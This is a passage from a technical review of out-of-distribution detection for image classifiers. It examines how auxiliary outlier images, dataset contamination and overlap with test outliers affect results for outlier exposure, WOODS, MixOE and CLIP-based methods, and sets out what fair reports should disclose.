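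Zhang and colleagues then compared detection on the full test sets with detection on the images that this audit had confirmed as outliers. The last two columns give the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability for an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier.

| Test set | Images with known classes | AUROC, full set | AUROC, confirmed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 75.2% | 84.4% |
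| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 88.4% | 88.8% |

Contamination makes detectors look much worse on Places and Species but hardly affects the result on Textures, even though a quarter of the Textures images contain known classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the contaminated images matter less in the full dataset than in the sample of 400. That is unlikely, because a random sample should contain about the same share of contaminated images as the full dataset.

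A better explanation is that the classifier does not recognise many of these objects. If the contaminated images looked the same to it as its own test images, their AUROC would be 50%. The figures in the table imply about 68% for the contaminated images in Species and 81% for those in Textures. These estimates are rough because the confirmed sets contain only 150 to 400 images each, but they suggest that a small or partly hidden object often has little effect on the classifier's confidence.

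This could change as classifiers improve. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein show a picture of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong network confidently recognises the pole and is marked wrong, while a weaker network misses the pole and is marked right for rejecting the picture. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent errors were images that did contain known classes.

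Their replacement test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image by eye, with a network's five most likely ImageNet classes displayed beside it as a reminder of what to look for. They removed any image that contained, or might contain, an object from a known class, and any that did not show the intended outlier, such as an image of an animal's tracks without the animal. They concluded that a difficult and clean test set requires this manual work, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the problem the test is meant to measure.

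## What happens when the auxiliary images overlap the test outliers?

An auxiliary set can be free of known classes and still make a test misleading. A test measures generalisation only if its outliers are new to the classifier. The auxiliary set and the test outliers can share:

- Images: the same photographs appear in both sets. A good score may then only show that the network has memorised them.
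- Classes: the photographs differ, but both sets show beavers, for example. Training on some beavers as outliers and testing on others is ordinary supervised recognition, with "outlier" as the label.
- Source or style: the classes differ, but the photographs come from the same collection, or researchers cropped and shrank them in the same way. The network may then flag a new kind of object because of how the picture looks and not because of what it shows.

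Removing duplicates deals with shared images, and comparing class lists deals with most shared classes. A shared source can survive both.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted no overlap between the auxiliary set and the test outliers, but for the CIFAR classifiers they removed only the CIFAR images. Other photographs of CIFAR-100 classes, such as beavers, remained, so the CIFAR-10 classifier's gain on CIFAR-100 does not reliably measure how well it handles unseen classes.

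However, shared classes do not guarantee a good result. The same collection contains many cats and trucks, yet the CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images as outliers.

### How overlap inflates an average

Suppose the auxiliary set covers 40% of the test outliers, and the detector has an AUROC of 99% on those and 80% on the rest. Every comparison behind the AUROC involves one outlier and one in-distribution image, so the pooled figure is a weighted average:

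$$0.4 \times 99\% + 0.6 \times 80\% = 87.6\%$$

If an ordinary classifier has an AUROC of 80% on both groups, outlier exposure appears to add 7.6 percentage points, but the detector's AUROC would still be 80% in a deployment where every outlier is new.

FPR95 averages in the same way when it is defined as the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The other version does not, because its threshold depends on the outliers. If the detector catches all the covered outliers, it needs to catch only 91.7% of the new ones to reach 95% overall.

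### The OpenOOD results

Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure under a stricter rule than the 2018 experiments, requiring that the auxiliary and test outliers share no classes. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and repeated each experiment three times. The auxiliary set was TIN-597 for the CIFAR classifiers and the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes for ImageNet-200. The table shows the average AUROC and includes rotation prediction for comparison. Rotation prediction uses no auxiliary images and trains the network to recognise both what an image shows and how far it has been rotated.

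| Classifier | Test outliers | Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | Outlier exposure | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 94.82% | 92.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 96.00% | 96.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 88.30% | 76.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 81.41% | 88.40% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 84.84% | 81.59% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 89.02% | 92.56% |

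Outlier exposure had the highest near AUROC in the main comparison for all three classifiers, but it did less well on far outliers. For CIFAR-100, seven methods without auxiliary images had a higher far AUROC, though most of their leads were smaller than outlier exposure's standard deviation between runs, which was 1.5 percentage points. Rotation prediction led by seven points, which is much too large a gap to be explained by variation between runs. For ImageNet-200, outlier exposure lowered the far AUROC by 1.1 points. This loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations were below 0.2 points.

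Zhang and colleagues conclude that auxiliary images help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. They attribute the high CIFAR-100 result on near outliers to the similarity between the auxiliary set, TIN-597, and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet are both subsets of ImageNet-1K, with different classes.

### Separating Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR

If this explanation is right, the CIFAR-100 classifier's gain on the near test sets should come from Tiny ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. We can check this with the separate results that Wan and colleagues list for outlier exposure, which almost certainly come from the same benchmark runs. The near figure is a simple average over the two test sets. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, that average is 88.3% and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 76.7%, so the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet is 2 × 88.3 − 76.7 = 99.9%.

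| Classifier | Near average | Other CIFAR dataset | Tiny ImageNet (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 76.7% | 99.9% |

The CIFAR-100 row looks much like the invented example, with almost perfect detection on one part of the test and mediocre detection on the other. If the ordinary classifier scored its average of 80.3% on both sets, outlier exposure added nearly 20 points on Tiny ImageNet and lost almost four on CIFAR-10. The true split may differ somewhat, but outlier exposure can only have helped on CIFAR-10 if the ordinary classifier scored below 76.7% there. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the same assumption gives a gain of 11 points on Tiny ImageNet and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, so some of the improvement extends to images from another source.

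The network probably recognises Tiny ImageNet partly by its source. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet both show animals and vehicles, so content alone is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between them. The CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images and the auxiliary images come from ImageNet, so any trace of origin helps the network tell the two apart in training. The same trace then marks Tiny ImageNet images as outliers. Zhang and colleagues left out older, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, whose obvious artefacts make detection trivial, but Tiny ImageNet and the auxiliary images still share a source.

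The ImageNet-200 result fits this account. Its labelled and auxiliary images both come from ImageNet-1K, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by source, and the gain on near outliers was only 1.5 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the image size, the number of classes and the test sets also changed.

However, a shared source isn't enough by itself to improve detection. Zhang and colleagues tested three other methods that train on auxiliary images: UDG, MixOE and MCD, which trains several output layers to disagree about those images. For CIFAR-100, these methods had a near AUROC between 77.1% and 81.0%, about the same as ordinary training. Training directly for uniform predictions seems to make much better use of the similarity between the auxiliary images and the test outliers.

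### Does outlier exposure need overlap?

The far results show that outlier exposure can also work when the auxiliary images do not closely resemble the test outliers. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the far AUROC by 5.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.7 for CIFAR-100, although the far outliers were digits, textures and scenes that look quite different from TIN-597's photographs of objects. Zhang and colleagues' claim that auxiliary images do not seem to help with far outliers holds for ImageNet-200, but for CIFAR-100 it holds only in comparison with the best other methods, not with ordinary training. The 2018 house-number classifier is an even clearer case of transfer, since it improved on letters and icons after training with natural images.

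*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "outlier" class. The network detected bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment used a reject class and only two kinds of training outlier, so it exaggerates the problem for a broad auxiliary set. Still, it shows that transfer to new outliers can depend on class similarity even when all the images come from the same source.

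### Training on a few known outliers

Overlap is legitimate when the aim is to recognise outliers that a system is known to encounter. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their version few-shot outlier exposure. They intend it for teams willing to collect a handful of known outliers for safety, and for owners who regularly retrain their systems and can add each outlier they discover to the training data.

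The method differs from ordinary outlier exposure in that it has no uniform target:

1. Take a Vision Transformer, a type of image network, that has already learned from ImageNet-21K, and fine-tune it on the known classes.
2. Use it to compute features for the labelled images and the few outliers.
3. Train a linear classifier on those features, with one output for each known class and one for each outlier class. A single output for all outliers also works.
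4. Add up the probabilities of the known classes. A low total marks an image as a likely outlier.

Step 3 repeats the outlier images so that all classes have about the same weight. When the known classes come from CIFAR-100, each has 500 labelled images. With only one outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class, each outlier image therefore appears 500 times as often as a labelled one.

The table shows the AUROC for different numbers of outlier images. The method in the first row uses no outlier images and scores each image by how far its features are from those of the known classes.

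| Outlier images per class | CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.23% | 98.52% |
| 1 | 98.70% | 98.96% |
| 3 | 99.16% | 99.17% |
| 10 | 99.46% | 99.29% |
| 100 | 99.67% | 99.50% |

Ten outlier images in total reduce the share of wrongly ordered pairs in the first column from 3.8% to 1.3%. Some of this gain may come from the new score. For comparison, Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%, although they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

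A few outlier images are enough because the network already has good features. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one outlier image per class gave an AUROC of only 88.7%. The earlier training also overlaps the test outliers, because ImageNet-21K contains labelled cats, trucks and ships. Even the 96.2% in the first row therefore comes from a test that includes classes the network had already seen.

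A network pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for one pretrained with labels and stopped early at a similar classification accuracy, which gives some idea of how much the labels matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found a related effect on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. AUROC was much higher for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their classification accuracy hardly differed from that of other strong models.

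Overlap can come from class names alone, without auxiliary images. Fort and colleagues gave the image-text model CLIP only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, and it detected CIFAR-10 images as outliers with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names as possible answers raised the AUROC to 94.7%. With house numbers as the outliers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

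### Learning from images collected in use

A deployed classifier encounters relevant outliers for free, but they arrive unlabelled and mixed with images of known classes. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, developed WOODS to learn from this mixture. It treats an image as an outlier if its energy $E$ is above zero, and solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[E(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0\right]$$

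subject to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[E(x_j) \ge 0\right] \le 0.05, \qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln f_{y_j}(x_j) \le \tau$$

The $\tilde{x}_i$ are the mixed images, the $x_j$ are the labelled ones, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. WOODS accepts as few mixed images as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the labelled images and keeping the classification loss below $\tau$. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set $\tau$ to twice the loss of the original classifier.

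Suppose 1,000 mixed images include 900 from known classes and 100 outliers. If the limit for labelled images also holds for similar unlabelled ones, the detector can reject at most 45 of the 900. The best it can do is accept only 855 images, which requires rejecting those 45 and all 100 outliers, even though the outliers aren't labelled.

In practice, WOODS replaces the yes-or-no counts with smooth functions and adds a penalty for breaking either limit. After each epoch, it increases the penalty if the network is still too far over a limit. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found that training on plant disease images was stable only with careful choices of how fast the penalties adapted and how large they could become.

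Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labelled data and mixed the other half with outliers, which made up 10% of each mixture. In their main experiment, the outliers in the mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers, so a network trained with SVHN was tested on SVHN. In another experiment, they came from 300K Random Images. The table shows the share of test outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

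| Test outliers | Outlier exposure, same dataset | Outlier exposure, 300K Random Images | WOODS, same dataset | WOODS, 300K Random Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.6% | 79.6% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.9% | 76.9% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 3.8% | 58.5% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 27.9% | 74.6% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 | 60.2% | 78.5% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 18.9% | 73.6% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

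Taking the auxiliary images from the same dataset as the test outliers, instead of from 300K Random Images, reduces the error of outlier exposure by 55 percentage points. Switching from outlier exposure to WOODS on the same mixtures reduces the error by only seven. Training also lasted 100 epochs with the same dataset and 50 with 300K Random Images, but the longer training is unlikely to explain a 55-point reduction.

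Removing the CIFAR-100 images from the mixture narrows the gap. With only 300K Random Images as the auxiliary set, outlier exposure accepted 45.0% of outliers on average, slightly fewer than the 46.6% for WOODS. On Places365, it accepted 55.7% of outliers, fewer than the 60.2% accepted by the version trained on a mixture containing Places365. WOODS is therefore most useful when the pool contains many images of known classes.

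In the same experiment, Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested that classifier on 300K Random Images itself. It accepted 44.3% of the images, almost the same as its average on the other five sets. CIFAR-100 and 300K Random Images both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the network could not separate them by source. A shared source for auxiliary and test images seems to help most when the labelled images come from somewhere else.

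Tuning WOODS also requires some information about the outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose its settings partly on a subset of the outlier data, so a team doing the same would have to identify some outliers by hand.

Later comparisons can make the results look more general than they are. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) uses the same setup and lists an average error of 7.8% for WOODS. This figure matches the result for WOODS-alt, a variant that detects outliers with a small additional network. Katz-Samuels and colleagues do not expect WOODS-alt to do as well as standard WOODS when new outliers differ from those in the mixture.

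### What a fair report should disclose

A single average cannot show whether a detector recognises familiar outliers or generalises to new ones. To make the difference visible, a paper should report:

- How it removed shared images and classes, and which collections the labelled, auxiliary and test images came from.
- Results for each test set, beside those of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture.
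- Which outliers it used to choose settings. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and kept those classes out of the test. The classes do not overlap, but the source does.
- What data the network saw in pretraining, including any labels.
- For deliberate overlap, how many outlier images it used, whether they had labels, and what share of an unlabelled mixture they made up.

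A method that trains on known outliers should also be tested on at least one unrelated set, because what helps with one kind of outlier can hurt with another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* showed this with a detector based on feature distances. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-1K improved detection on ImageNet-OOD but worsened it on Textures and on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs.

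*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) includes such a check. It trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with SVHN, CIFAR-10 or generated near outliers as the auxiliary set, and used Tiny ImageNet only for testing.

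## Does the method still work for ImageNet-scale and fine-grained classifiers?

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers with ten or 100 classes. Suitable auxiliary images are harder to find for larger or more specialised classifiers. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K cover so much of what people photograph that few pictures clearly fall outside all of them. For a classifier of bird species, almost every photograph is an outlier, but the outliers it is most likely to receive are birds of other species, and a collection of chairs, houses and dogs contains nothing like them.

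As with the unfamiliar scenes in the Places365 test, the outlier term does little to lower confidence on an unfamiliar warbler, which looks more like the labelled birds than like any auxiliary image. Adding birds to the auxiliary set would help only if someone made sure none of them belonged to the known species.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested both ImageNet-scale and fine-grained classifiers. Outlier exposure gave almost perfect results on the paper's CIFAR-10 tests but made average detection worse on its large benchmark. How serious this failure is depends partly on what the benchmark counts as an outlier.

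### Semantic and covariate shift

Wang, Vaze and Han divide the attributes of an image into two groups. Semantic attributes, $Y_S$, determine its class, as the shape of a beak helps to determine a bird's species. Covariate attributes, $Y_C$, such as lighting or artistic style, can change without changing the class. Test images can differ from training images in either group:

$$\text{semantic shift: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \ne p_{\text{train}}(Y_S), \qquad \text{covariate shift: } p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \ne p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

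For a system trained to recognise cars in daylight, a bicycle is a semantic shift because it belongs to none of the known classes, while a car at night, which still belongs to a known class, is a covariate shift.

The large benchmark includes both semantic and covariate shift. For semantic shift, it uses new classes from ImageNet-21K, and it tests bird, car and aircraft classifiers on classes held out of their training data. For covariate shift, it uses ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes. A detector therefore gets credit for flagging a drawing of a dog, even if the classifier correctly calls it a dog.

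Wang, Vaze and Han recognise this conflict and propose another measure, outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a success when the detector accepts an image that the classifier names correctly, or rejects a shifted image that the classifier would have named wrongly. Suppose a classifier names 60 of 100 drawings correctly. If the detector accepts 45 of those 60 and rejects 35 of the other 40, the outlier-aware accuracy is 80%. Rejecting all 100 drawings would score only 40%.

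### From CIFAR-10 to the large benchmark

Wang, Vaze and Han trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 300K Random Images as the auxiliary set. Outlier exposure raised the mean AUROC over six outlier sets from 93.41% to 98.57%, while classification accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.2%.

Most of this benefit disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the mean AUROC rose only from 78.7% to 79.6%. Detection improved by about ten percentage points on SVHN and nine on Textures, but got worse by four to seven points on iSUN, LSUN, and a resized version of LSUN. Having more classes may therefore reduce the benefit well before there are a thousand of them.

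The experiment on the large benchmark used a ResNet-50 and scored images by their largest logit instead of their largest probability. The auxiliary set was either Places or YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million photographs from Flickr. Outlier exposure did worse with both sets than ordinary training, which had a mean AUROC of 82.71%. The paper gives means of 78.88% with Places and 71.51% with YFCC-15M, but its individual results average 79.06% and 73.97%.

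The mean hides large differences between the tests. This table averages the easy and hard versions of each test with new classes:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, Places | Outlier exposure, YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images of known classes (ImageNet-C) | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Artistic images of known classes (ImageNet-R) | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| New ImageNet classes | 77.7% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
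| New bird species | 83.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| New car models | 88.1% | 84.9% | 77.7% |
| New aircraft models | 86.6% | 83.8% | 70.4% |

With Places, outlier exposure slightly improved the detection of new ImageNet classes. The overall decline came from the fine-grained classifiers and the altered images of known classes. The lower AUROC on altered images seems unlikely to mean that the classifier recognised them better, which would be welcome. Averaged over thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy using the maximum softmax probability was 66.1% for ordinary training and 62.3% for outlier exposure with YFCC-15M. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy on altered images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

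The choice of score does not explain the poor results on birds. With the maximum softmax probability, outlier exposure with Places lowered the AUROC on new species even further, from 83.8% to 72.5%.

Contamination may explain part of the decline. Wang, Vaze and Han do not mention screening Places or YFCC-15M for the classes in the large benchmark. More than half of the Places images in the earlier audit contained ImageNet-1K objects, and the 15 million Flickr photographs in YFCC-15M surely include many birds, cars and aircraft.

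YFCC-15M works well as an auxiliary set for some tasks and poorly for others. On the six CIFAR-10 tests, it gave a mean AUROC of 97.5%, about one percentage point below 300K Random Images. The gap was larger when Wang, Vaze and Han trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the others as outliers. Ordinary training had an AUROC of 91.8%, which outlier exposure raised to 96.3% with 300K Random Images but lowered to 90.2% with YFCC-15M.

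300K Random Images excludes pictures of CIFAR classes, so the gain in that comparison probably doesn't come only from training on the held-out classes. It may help that CIFAR and 300K Random Images come from the same source, because the network then has to separate them by content. It can separate CIFAR from YFCC-15M by differences in image quality or processing, which don't help it recognise a new CIFAR class.

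### Distance from the auxiliary set

Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the difference between small and large benchmarks to how closely the auxiliary images resemble the test outliers. They measured this in two ways. The first takes the feature vector $z_i$ of each of $n$ test outliers, scaled to length 1, and averages its distance $d$ to the $K$ nearest auxiliary images:

$$D_{\text{nn}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d\left(z_i, z_{i,j}^{\text{aux}}\right)$$

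The second compares the two collections as wholes. It uses a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that measures the similarity of two images, here with the help of deep features. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\kappa(a,a')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\kappa(o,o')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\kappa(a,o)\right]$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are random auxiliary images and $o$ and $o'$ are random test outliers. It is zero if the two collections have the same distribution.

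The measures can disagree. Suppose the auxiliary set is half textures and half scenes, while all the test outliers are textures. Every test outlier may have a very close neighbour in the auxiliary set, so $D_{\text{nn}}$ is small. But if $\kappa$ is 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the squared discrepancy is $0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, because the scenes in the auxiliary set have no counterpart among the test outliers.

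By both measures, AUROC fell as the test outliers got farther from the auxiliary set. But this correlation is based on only a few auxiliary sets, which differ in more than distance. Test images that are far from the auxiliary set may also be close to the labelled images, which makes them hard for any detector. For example, a slightly blurred dog from ImageNet-C should have labelled dogs as its nearest neighbours, however good the auxiliary set is. A stronger test would move the auxiliary set closer to the outliers while keeping its size, source and contamination the same.

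### Mixing known and auxiliary images

MixOE creates training images between the known classes and the auxiliary set. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, developed it for fine-grained classifiers. It combines a labelled image $x$ with an auxiliary image $x'$ and mixes their targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = s\,x + (1-s)\,x', \qquad \tilde{y} = s\,y + (1-s)\,u$$

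Here $y$ gives the correct class a probability of 1, $u$ is the uniform distribution, and $s$ is a random share between 0 and 1. A second version pastes part of one image onto the other instead of blending their pixels. The network trains on the mixed images with cross-entropy against $\tilde{y}$, in addition to its usual training on labelled images. If $s$ were always 0, this would be plain outlier exposure.

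Suppose a classifier knows 150 car models and a training image is 60% car and 40% chair. The target probability for the correct car model is $0.6 + 0.4/150$, or about 60%. The image's features can fall between those of known cars and ordinary auxiliary images, even though it does not look like a new car model. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the features and found that many new fine-grained classes lay in a region that the original auxiliary images did not cover.

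Researchers trained classifiers for aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, with 90 to 200 known classes each, and held out other classes from the same collections as near outliers. For each classifier, the other three collections served as far outliers. The auxiliary images came from WebVision, a set of web pictures found by searching for ImageNet class names. The researchers removed about 491,000 pictures related to the four subjects, which left 1.9 million.

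The table shows the share of outliers caught at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. The MixOE figures are for the version that pastes images together.

| Classifier | Far, ordinary | Far, outlier exposure | Far, MixOE | Near, ordinary | Near, outlier exposure | Near, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
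| Cars | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

Plain outlier exposure almost eliminated errors on far outliers for three of the four classifiers, but it caught slightly fewer near outliers than ordinary training did. For example, the bird classifier learned to reject cars but got no better at rejecting new bird species. MixOE improved the detection of near outliers for all four classifiers, though the bird classifier still missed almost three quarters of the photographs of new species.

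The losses from plain outlier exposure on near outliers are small compared with the drops that Wang, Vaze and Han found using YFCC-15M. The training and measures differ, but the contrast fits the contamination explanation, since Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues removed related pictures from their auxiliary set. Their classifiers all started from a network trained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, but this earlier training on birds was not enough to solve the problem.

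Mixing only labelled images with each other also helped with near outliers, though less than MixOE, and rarely helped with far ones. Adding this kind of mixing to plain outlier exposure as a separate loss lowered accuracy by up to 10%, which Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues attribute to similar features receiving contradictory targets. MixOE raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, perhaps because the mixed images act as extra training data where labelled photographs are scarce.

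MixOE's benefit has not carried over to classifiers with more varied classes. On ImageNet-200, Wan and colleagues list an AUROC on near outliers of 82.6% for MixOE and 84.5% for plain outlier exposure. When a network must recognise many different kinds of object, a blend of a training image and an outlier may not resemble an unfamiliar class closely enough.

### An outlier class for apple leaves

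*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests a classifier with five narrow classes: healthy apple leaves and leaves with one of four diseases. It has 8,527 labelled training images and 1,600 auxiliary images from ImageNet-O, a set of objects outside the ImageNet-1K classes. The study compares outlier exposure with a sixth output for outliers, using the same auxiliary images. These are the AUROC values:

| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
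|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no auxiliary images | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margin loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Explicit outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The paper treats the outlier class as an approximate upper bound because that method uses labelled outliers from the start. Outlier exposure also uses labelled outliers, from the same auxiliary images, but the two methods train differently. The network with an outlier class started again from ImageNet weights and learned separate yes-or-no outputs, while outlier exposure fine-tuned the finished classifier at a much lower learning rate. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to the uniform target alone, especially since Bitterwolf and colleagues found little average difference between the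 two approaches on CIFAR.

The tests also suit an outlier class, because apple leaves look alike and differ in obvious ways from cars, textures and flowers. An unfamiliar leaf disease would be a better equivalent of a new bird species, but the study does not include one.

The improvement on flowers is hard to measure because the paper gives the ordinary classifier an AUROC of 41.5% in its table and 58% in its text. A post-hoc score based on distance to the nearest labelled images in feature space reached 81% with the same classifier, almost as high as outlier exposure. So the ordinary classifier had already learned most of the information needed to separate flowers from leaves, but its class probabilities did not reflect it.

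Training was also less stable with so few images. Training from scratch with the outlier term did not converge reliably, and a large outlier weight combined with a high learning rate made predictions nearly uniform on apple leaves too. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and an initial period of ordinary classification training solved the problem.

### ImageNet-1K and post-hoc methods

In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plain outlier exposure did better than the best post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet-1K, where the classifier was a ResNet-50 and the auxiliary set was a version of ImageNet-21K. The table shows the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

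| Method | Auxiliary images | Average | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 75.2% | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 49.5% | 27.9% | 71.2% |
| Kernel PCA | No | 48.6% | 29.7% | 67.9% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 61.9% | – | – |
| MixOE | Yes | 70.1% | – | – |
| VPC | Yes | 56.5% | 49.8% | 63.3% |
| RecOE | Yes | 36.3% | 31.5% | 41.2% |

Kernel PCA measures how poorly an image's features fit the main patterns of variation in the labelled data. VPC trains the features around fixed geometric reference points. Plain outlier exposure improves on the maximum softmax probability by 13 percentage points, but the better post-hoc methods improve on that baseline by twice as much without any auxiliary images.

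The comparison is not completely fair, because the post-hoc methods used a network with 68.7% classification accuracy, compared with 75.9% after outlier exposure. Some of outlier exposure's advantage over the maximum softmax probability may come from the better classifier. Places, one of the four test sets, is also heavily contaminated.

RecOE's results suggest that auxiliary images can still help at this scale. It accepted many fewer near outliers than the post-hoc methods, though Mahalanobis++ and kernel PCA did slightly better on far outliers. However, RecOE doesn't train the classifier toward a uniform target, so its results support only the use of auxiliary images.

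*Fi-ImageNet-1k* shows that there is still room for improvement, even with much larger pretrained networks. Its 655 outliers are ImageNet-1K validation images that were mislabeled and belong to none of the known classes. One shows a Denison barb, a kind of fish, labeled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or species.

These outliers went through the same collection process as the known images, so a detector cannot easily recognise them by their source. The best combination of a post-hoc detector and a supervised classifier still accepted 64.4% of them as known. Its classifier was DINOv3-7B, a very large network trained on unlabelled images, with a final layer trained on ImageNet-1K. The best combination for a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. The comparison did not include outlier exposure, but an auxiliary set would need classes similarly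 close to the known ones to address this kind of error directly.

### Using auxiliary images with CLIP

CLIP's broad training makes it a strong starting point for detecting outliers, but fine-tuning can damage what it has already learned.

Wang, Vaze and Han fine-tuned CLIP by outlier exposure with YFCC-15M as the auxiliary set, using more than 20 datasets in turn as the in-distribution data. They found no clear relationship between detection performance and distance from the auxiliary set. They suggest this is because CLIP had already learned from YFCC-15M, and training it to treat those images as outliers harmed its features. The relationship they found with ordinary classifiers therefore does not extend reliably to pretrained models.

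De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, avoid this problem by leaving CLIP unchanged. Their method, Voyager, uses auxiliary images to learn which of CLIP's layers to trust for each image:

1. Compare the image's features at every layer with the class names, and compute a confidence score for each layer.
2. Form many combinations of layers, each including the last one, and average the scores within each combination.
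3. Train a small network, the router, to choose combinations that give high scores to a few labelled images and low scores to auxiliary images.
4. At test time, let the router choose a combination for each new image, and use that combination's score to detect outliers.

The method collects its auxiliary images by searching Wikimedia Commons for words at least two steps away from every known class in WordNet. This removes direct matches but keeps some related concepts.

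On ImageNet-1K, Voyager accepted an average of 18.9% of outliers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. The strongest comparable method that learns text prompts for CLIP accepted about 27.7%, and an earlier method that combines a fixed set of layers accepted 30.7%.

Both the router and the source of its training images matter in De la Jara and colleagues' comparison, though they credit the router more. The same router accepted 26.7% of outliers when it was trained on crops of the known images instead of web images. The web images therefore account for almost eight points of the 12-point improvement over the fixed combination. Giving the web images to methods that learn prompts barely helped them.

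The word filter does not compare the web images with the test outliers, so some classes may overlap. Voyager is also not outlier exposure in the original sense, because it never trains the classifier toward uniform predictions.
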